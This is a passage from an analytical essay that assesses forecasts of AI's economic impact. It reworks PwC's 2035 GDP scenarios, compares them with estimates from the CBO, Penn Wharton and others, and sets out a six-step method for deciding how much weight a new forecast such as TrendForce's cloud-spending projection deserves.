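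PwC's and McKinsey's GDP forecasts have so far been less accurate than a forecast that AI would add nothing. Firms' ordinary growth forecasts are much more cautious than those in their AI reports. Karger and colleagues compared the economists' growth forecast of 2.5% for 2025 to 2029 with nine others, including those of Goldman Sachs and Deloitte, and eight of the nine were between 1.9% and 2.1%.

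Forecasters who are independent of clients aren't always cautious either. The two highest of the fourteen growth forecasts in Cunningham's table come from an academic paper and a research institute. Korinek and Suh's scenario of full automation within 20 years has growth of about 18% a year, and a model from Epoch AI gives 30%, although its lead author doesn't expect that much. Korinek's later scenarios for Anthropic also vary widely. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown 2026) gives US GDP at the start of 2030 as $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one, compared with $33.6 trillion without AI. None of these forecasts can be scored yet, so nobody can say whether academics have been better than banks at forecasting AI's effect on growth.

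Forrester's jobs forecast was less accurate than assuming that AI would have no visible effect on total employment by 2025. Goldman's estimate of 300 million exposed jobs has no date, so it can't be compared with an outcome.

Forecasts of AI's business value have no fair comparison. When McKinsey estimated in 2013 how much AI would save by 2025, there were no figures on past savings to extrapolate from, and no outside panel answered the same question. The estimate was much too high, but economists asked in 2013 might have been just as wrong.

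## Deciding how much weight to give a new forecast

Forecasts of AI's value and its effect on GDP have mostly been too high or are on course to be, while forecasts of AI spending have been too low, so neither trusting a new report nor cutting its figure by a fixed amount will work in every case. The six steps below are a better way to decide, and they work best if the reader writes down a rough range before opening the report, because a large number is hard to ignore once they have seen it.

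1. Classify the quantity. For example, the consultancy Bain puts $4.7 trillion of "profits at stake" by 2035, but $1.3 trillion of this is profit that would move from one company to another.
2. Look up how forecasts of that kind have done.
3. Find the two or three inputs that drive the result, and vary them.
4. Note who paid for the report and who gains from a high figure.
5. Compare it with an estimate by someone who used different inputs and has nothing to sell.
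6. State a range, and how far the report moved it.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 mostly involve looking things up. Steps 3 and 6 require judgement, as does choosing a fair comparison in step 5.

### PwC's forecast for 2035

In April 2025 PwC said that AI could raise world GDP by up to 15 percentage points by 2035. PwC's main report on the research, *The leader’s guide to value in motion* (Hawk, van Hoof and colleagues, 2025), calls this an "upper bound" and "a thought experiment, not a forecast", and PwC gave no probability for it. The closest comparisons are PwC's and McKinsey's earlier GDP forecasts, which are on course to be too high by a factor of four or five.

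The method document, PwC's *Value in motion*, describes three scenarios.

| | Trust-Based Transformation | Tense Transition | Turbulent Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | Mostly responsible, with global cooperation | Cautious, with separate national systems | Often reckless, so trust falls |
| Productivity gain from adopting AI | 33% | 17% | 1% |
| New human tasks for every ten that AI takes over | 12 | 10 | 8 |
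| AI's addition to world GDP by 2035 | 15 points | 8 points | 1 point |

PwC first simulated how a single company decides whether to use AI. It rated the strength of the links between factors such as investment and public trust on a scale from extra small to extra large, with each size having twice the effect of the one below it. It then combined responsible, typical and reckless companies in different proportions to forecast adoption. Finally, it entered adoption and the change in human tasks into a model of world trade and production, the same general type of model it used in 2017.

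PwC's headline forecast rose from a 14% gain in GDP in 2030 to a 15% gain in 2035, even though PwC had dropped the largest source of the earlier gain. In its 2017 study, 58% of the gain in 2030 came from better products, more personalised products and time saved by consumers. The AI inputs for 2035 include none of these, so the 15% gain must come from productivity and new tasks. In the 2017 study, productivity contributed less than 6% of GDP.

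PwC also stopped using its own statistical estimates of how AI affects productivity and relied on published research instead. It added a scenario, absent from the 2017 study, in which AI does little for productivity.

PwC built all three scenarios on the same baseline. It started from a standard "middle of the road" projection of world growth between 2023 and 2035, and cut that growth by 20% because the projection already assumes some progress in AI. It based the 20% on a 2011 McKinsey study of the internet. It then subtracted the expected damage from climate change, using a paper that the journal *Nature* later retracted. PwC disclosed the retraction in December 2025 and noted that a correction wouldn't change how the scenarios compare.

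The 20% cut to projected growth matters more for anyone using the result. If the world economy was 100 in 2023, PwC's baseline for 2035, before climate damage, is 133. The original projection must have been about 141, since 33 ÷ 0.8 is about 41. In the middle scenario AI adds 8 points, which only restores the growth PwC had removed. In the best scenario AI adds 15 points, which puts the economy 7 points above the original projection. Someone who already uses an ordinary growth forecast should therefore add at most 7 points to it for AI, not 15.

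### The claim as a yearly growth rate

PwC's figure of 15 percentage points best matches its claim of one extra point of growth a year if the 15 points are a share of the 2023 economy. But Hawk and colleagues use 2035 as the baseline, writing that GDP that year could be nearly 15% higher than it would be without AI.

Two other figures suggest that the 15 points are a share of the 2023 economy. Hawk and colleagues put climate damage at nearly 7%, which lowers the baseline from 133 to 126. That drop equals 7% of the 2023 economy, whereas subtracting 7% of 133 would leave 124. PwC's *Three tomorrows* also describes a rise from $132 trillion to $144 trillion as 11%. The $12 trillion increase is 9% of $132 trillion, but about 11% of what the world produced in 2023.

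On that reading, yearly growth over the twelve years is

without AI: 1.26^(1/12) − 1 = 1.9%

with AI: 1.41^(1/12) − 1 = 2.9%

The difference is one percentage point a year, which matches the press release, and AI raises GDP in 2035 to about 12% above the baseline (15 ÷ 126). On the other reading, AI would have to add 1.2 points a year.

If AI were adding one percentage point a year to world GDP, it would have added about 3% by 2026, which is very unlikely given how little effect most companies report. If it has added nothing so far, it will have to add about 1.3 points a year from 2027 to 2035 to reach the same total.

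### Varying productivity and adoption

The productivity gain per company seems to drive the effect on GDP. Both are about twice as large in PwC's best scenario as in the middle one.

PwC based this input on *Artificial intelligence and firm-level productivity* (Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer, 2023), along with a wider review of research. The paper covers 5,851 German firms in 2018, before generative AI, and compares the sales of those that did and didn't use AI, allowing for differences in staff, equipment and materials.

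| Method | Extra sales of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| Basic comparison | 13.9% |
| Also allowing for age, industry, research and software spending | 5.5–5.7% |
| Trying to isolate cause and effect, with non-users weighted to resemble users | 30–33% |
| Comparing sales growth from 2017 to 2018 | 1.2–6.2% |

The 33% estimate is very uncertain. Its standard error is 16 points, so the 95% range runs from about 2% to 65%. Without the weighting, the same method implied that AI more than tripled a firm's sales, a result the researchers found unintuitive.

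PwC's highest input matches the 33%, its lowest is close to the 1.2%, and its middle one is halfway between the other two. If PwC chose its inputs this way, the gap between its scenarios comes mostly from applying different statistical methods to much the same firms. PwC attributes the gap to how responsibly companies use AI, which Czarnitzki and colleagues didn't measure.

Part of a company's gain may also be its rivals' loss. If an online shop uses AI to win customers from another shop, it sells more with the same staff, but the economy gains much less than the shop does.

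PwC's method document doesn't give its adoption figures. In a companion article, *Could net-zero AI become a reality?*, Bernard, de Lange and colleagues (2025) use an example in which the share of business activity that AI supports rises from 12% to 32% in ten years. Their energy forecast implies a smaller rise. They assume that each point of adoption improves energy efficiency by 0.1 points, and they expect savings of at most 1.3% outside data centres, which corresponds to adoption about 13 points above their baseline.

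A reader can't rerun PwC's model, but a simple formula comes close to its results:

gain in GDP = rise in adoption × productivity gain per adopter × 1.5

The factor of 1.5 allows for the extra equipment that firms install when productivity rises. If adoption rises by 24 points, the formula gives 12% for PwC's best scenario (0.24 × 0.33 × 1.5) and 6% for its middle one. These match PwC's 15 and 8 points when those are expressed as shares of the 2035 baseline. PwC's model may have reached the same results in another way, so the match doesn't prove that PwC assumed 24 points.

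The table shows what the formula gives for other inputs. The 42-point rise is what UK officials assumed for the ten years to 2034.

| Productivity gain per adopter | Adoption up 13 points | Up 24 points | Up 42 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 5.6% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 17% | 3.3% | 6.1% | 10.7% |
| 33% | 6.4% | 11.9% | 20.8% |

Across these inputs, adoption changes the answer by a factor of about three and productivity changes it by a factor of 27. Readers checking the forecast should therefore spend most of their time on the productivity figure.

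The choice of inputs is a matter of judgement, but 10% seems a reasonable middle value for the productivity gain. It is well above the 2018 figure of 5.6% because AI has improved so much since then, but below PwC's 17% because nine in ten executives in a recent survey reported no effect on productivity. Combined with a 24-point rise in adoption, it gives a GDP gain of 3.6%. The low estimate is 1.1%, using 5.6% and the smallest rise in adoption, and the high estimate is 10.7%, using 17% and the largest rise.

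### From PwC's figure to a range

PwC gains if companies believe its 15-point figure. The press release announcing it also promoted PwC's software for managing AI agents and its alliances with companies such as Microsoft, Google Cloud and OpenAI. That is a reason to check the inputs carefully, but it doesn't show whether they are too high or too low.

Most forecasters with no AI services to sell expect much less. According to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*, the US Congressional Budget Office expects AI investment and use to add 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade. That would raise GDP by about 1.5% once firms have installed the equipment to match. The Penn Wharton Budget Model also projects a gain of 1.5% by 2035, and nearly 3% by 2055. The OECD's middle scenario for the UK is much higher, at about 10% over ten years.

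Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026) lists estimates from 0.7% to 12% over 10 to 20 years. (It gives 2% to 6% for Aghion and Bunel, whose main inputs produce 6.8% in ten years, so summary tables need checking too.)

Someone who knew these estimates before reading PwC's report might have expected AI to raise world GDP by 2.5% by 2035, with an 80% chance of a gain between 0.5% and 8%. The 2.5% figure is near the low estimates because most of the estimates are for rich countries, and AI will probably spread more slowly elsewhere.

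The last step is to decide how much weight to give PwC's calculation against that starting range. One fifth seems fair. The forecast has a poor record behind it and its main input seems to come from a single study, but its method is unusually open.

| | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading the report | 0.5% | 2.5% | 8% | Judgement |
| PwC's calculation with other inputs | 1.1% | 3.6% | 10.7% | Arithmetic on judged inputs |
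| After reading (four fifths of the first row, one fifth of the second) | 0.6% | 2.7% | 8.5% | Arithmetic with a judged weight |

The report moved the middle estimate by 0.2 percentage points. If the reader had given the same weight to the headline's 12%, the estimate would have risen to 4.4%. Under the adjusted range, the chance that AI adds 12% or more by 2035 is perhaps 5%. Someone who expects AI to take over most office work within a few years would reasonably choose higher inputs and get a higher range.

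### A spending forecast for 2027

The forecast in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* deserves much more weight. The research firm TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies to invest $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027.

TrendForce's forecast for 2027 starts from 2026 spending, which is almost known. *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that four of the nine companies said in late October that they would spend $720 billion to $740 billion this year, a range of less than 3%. If the nine companies' spending didn't grow at all in 2027, TrendForce's forecast would have an error ratio of 1.6. If spending doubled again, the ratio would be 0.8. By contrast, defensible choices of inputs can change PwC's result by a factor of ten.

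Forecasters still disagree about how fast cloud companies' spending will grow. 金融界's *摩根士丹利预计2027年全球云计算资本支出达1.2万亿美元* (2026) reports that in August Morgan Stanley expected it to reach $1.2 trillion in 2027, a rise of 30%, while TrendForce expects a rise of 60%. The two may not count the same companies. Morgan Stanley had just raised its forecast by $170 billion, and TrendForce had raised its growth forecast from 50%. Since such forecasts have usually been too low, a range of $1.2 trillion to $1.9 trillion seems reasonable.

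TrendForce's forecast deserves perhaps three quarters of the weight in a reader's own estimate, but only if that estimate is of how much companies will spend. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) notes that higher equipment costs are part of the increase, so computing capacity will grow more slowly than spending. A forecast for 2028 would deserve less weight, because companies have committed to less of that year's spending.

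### Mistakes in discounting

No single discount works for every forecast. Dividing GDP forecasts by four may bring them closer to the outcome, but it would have turned IDC's $110 billion forecast of AI spending in 2024 into $27 billion, when the actual figure was at least $228 billion. A fixed discount makes little sense even within PwC's report, because the 15-point scenario is probably far too high while the 1-point scenario may be too low.

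Another mistake is to count reports as independent when they share inputs. Penn Wharton Budget Model built its estimate on Acemoglu's framework, so the fact that both are low is weaker evidence than it seems. If the errors of n forecasts have an average correlation of r, together they are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasts. Five forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are worth only 1.2. Nobody knows the real correlation between AI forecasts, but a reader can check whether they cite the same studies. News coverage adds to the problem, because ten articles about TrendForce's forecast are still one forecast.

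The fact that past forecasts were too high does not mean a new one will be. McKinsey made its 2013 estimate when AI could do little office work, and Czarnitzki and colleagues studied firms using the AI of 2018. The AI of late 2026 is far more capable. Forecasts have been too high so far because each adopter gained less than predicted, and better AI could raise those gains.

AI has improved enormously since 2023 without a clear effect on national productivity. It is sensible to keep the top of the range high and decide in advance what evidence would justify raising the central estimate. For example, if half of executives reported higher productivity from AI, instead of a tenth, an estimate of a 10% gain per adopter would probably be too low.

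A forecast of faster growth can also be more modest than it sounds. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes an optimistic scenario in which US productivity grows 2.5% a year for five years, compared with 1.8% over the past decade. If AI caused the whole difference, it would add about 3.5% to output per hour over the five years. Someone who thinks PwC's 15 points are far too high could still consider that gain quite possible.

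### What the reports are good for

A report can be wrong about the total and still be useful for comparing industries or regions. In PwC's *Envisioning three tomorrows* (2025), the best scenario raises real earnings 13% to 15% above the baseline in Asia-Pacific and Western Europe, but only 6% to 10% in Africa and Latin America. If PwC's productivity input is three times too high everywhere, the total will be far off, but the ranking of regions may hold. The ranking is less reliable if the error differs between regions, for example because companies in some regions have less access to computing power.

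Bain sorts industries by how AI could change competition. It expects AI to replace the way companies deliver customer support, IT services and online tutoring, while hotels would keep much the same business but compete on how well they use AI. A hotel manager can use that distinction without believing Bain's $4.7 trillion figure. Bain also includes its own industry, management consulting, among those it expects AI to change fundamentally, so the classification doesn't obviously promote its own business.

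Lists of uses, such as McKinsey's 63 for generative AI, also give a manager somewhere to start, whatever they add up to.

Detailed methods help readers see what a forecast depends on. PwC published the 33%, 17% and 1% figures and named the study behind them, and without that nobody outside the firm could have seen how much its forecast depends on a single input.

### What firms could publish

Adding probabilities would improve these forecasts the most. Suppose PwC had given its three scenarios chances of 10%, 40% and 50%. The average gain would have been 5.2 points (0.1 × 15 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.5 × 1), a better number for newspapers to quote than 15. Over many forecasts, readers could also have checked whether outcomes that PwC gave a 10% chance happened about a tenth of the time.

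A company that uses PwC's scenarios to plan an investment has to guess how likely each one is. PwC's economists spent more than a year on the research and are better placed to make that guess than most of its readers, even if nobody knows the probabilities of such different futures.

Interim figures would let people check a forecast before its target date. Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023) reports that Goldman Sachs published interim figures for AI's boost to US growth, along with total growth forecasts of 2% for 2027 and 2.3% for 2034. But AI's boost is too small to measure in the first years, so the forecast's inputs would make better milestones than GDP. For example, PwC could state what share of business activity it expects AI to support in 2028 and how much more productive it expects companies using AI to be, then check both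 with a survey.

The most useful addition would be a review of past forecasts, including the ones that went badly. McKinsey did this for the Internet of Things. PwC's 2025 method document doesn't list its 2017 study as a reference, although both put AI's largest possible gain at about 15%. The 2017 study charted the expected gain for every year to 2030, so PwC could already compare that path with what has happened.
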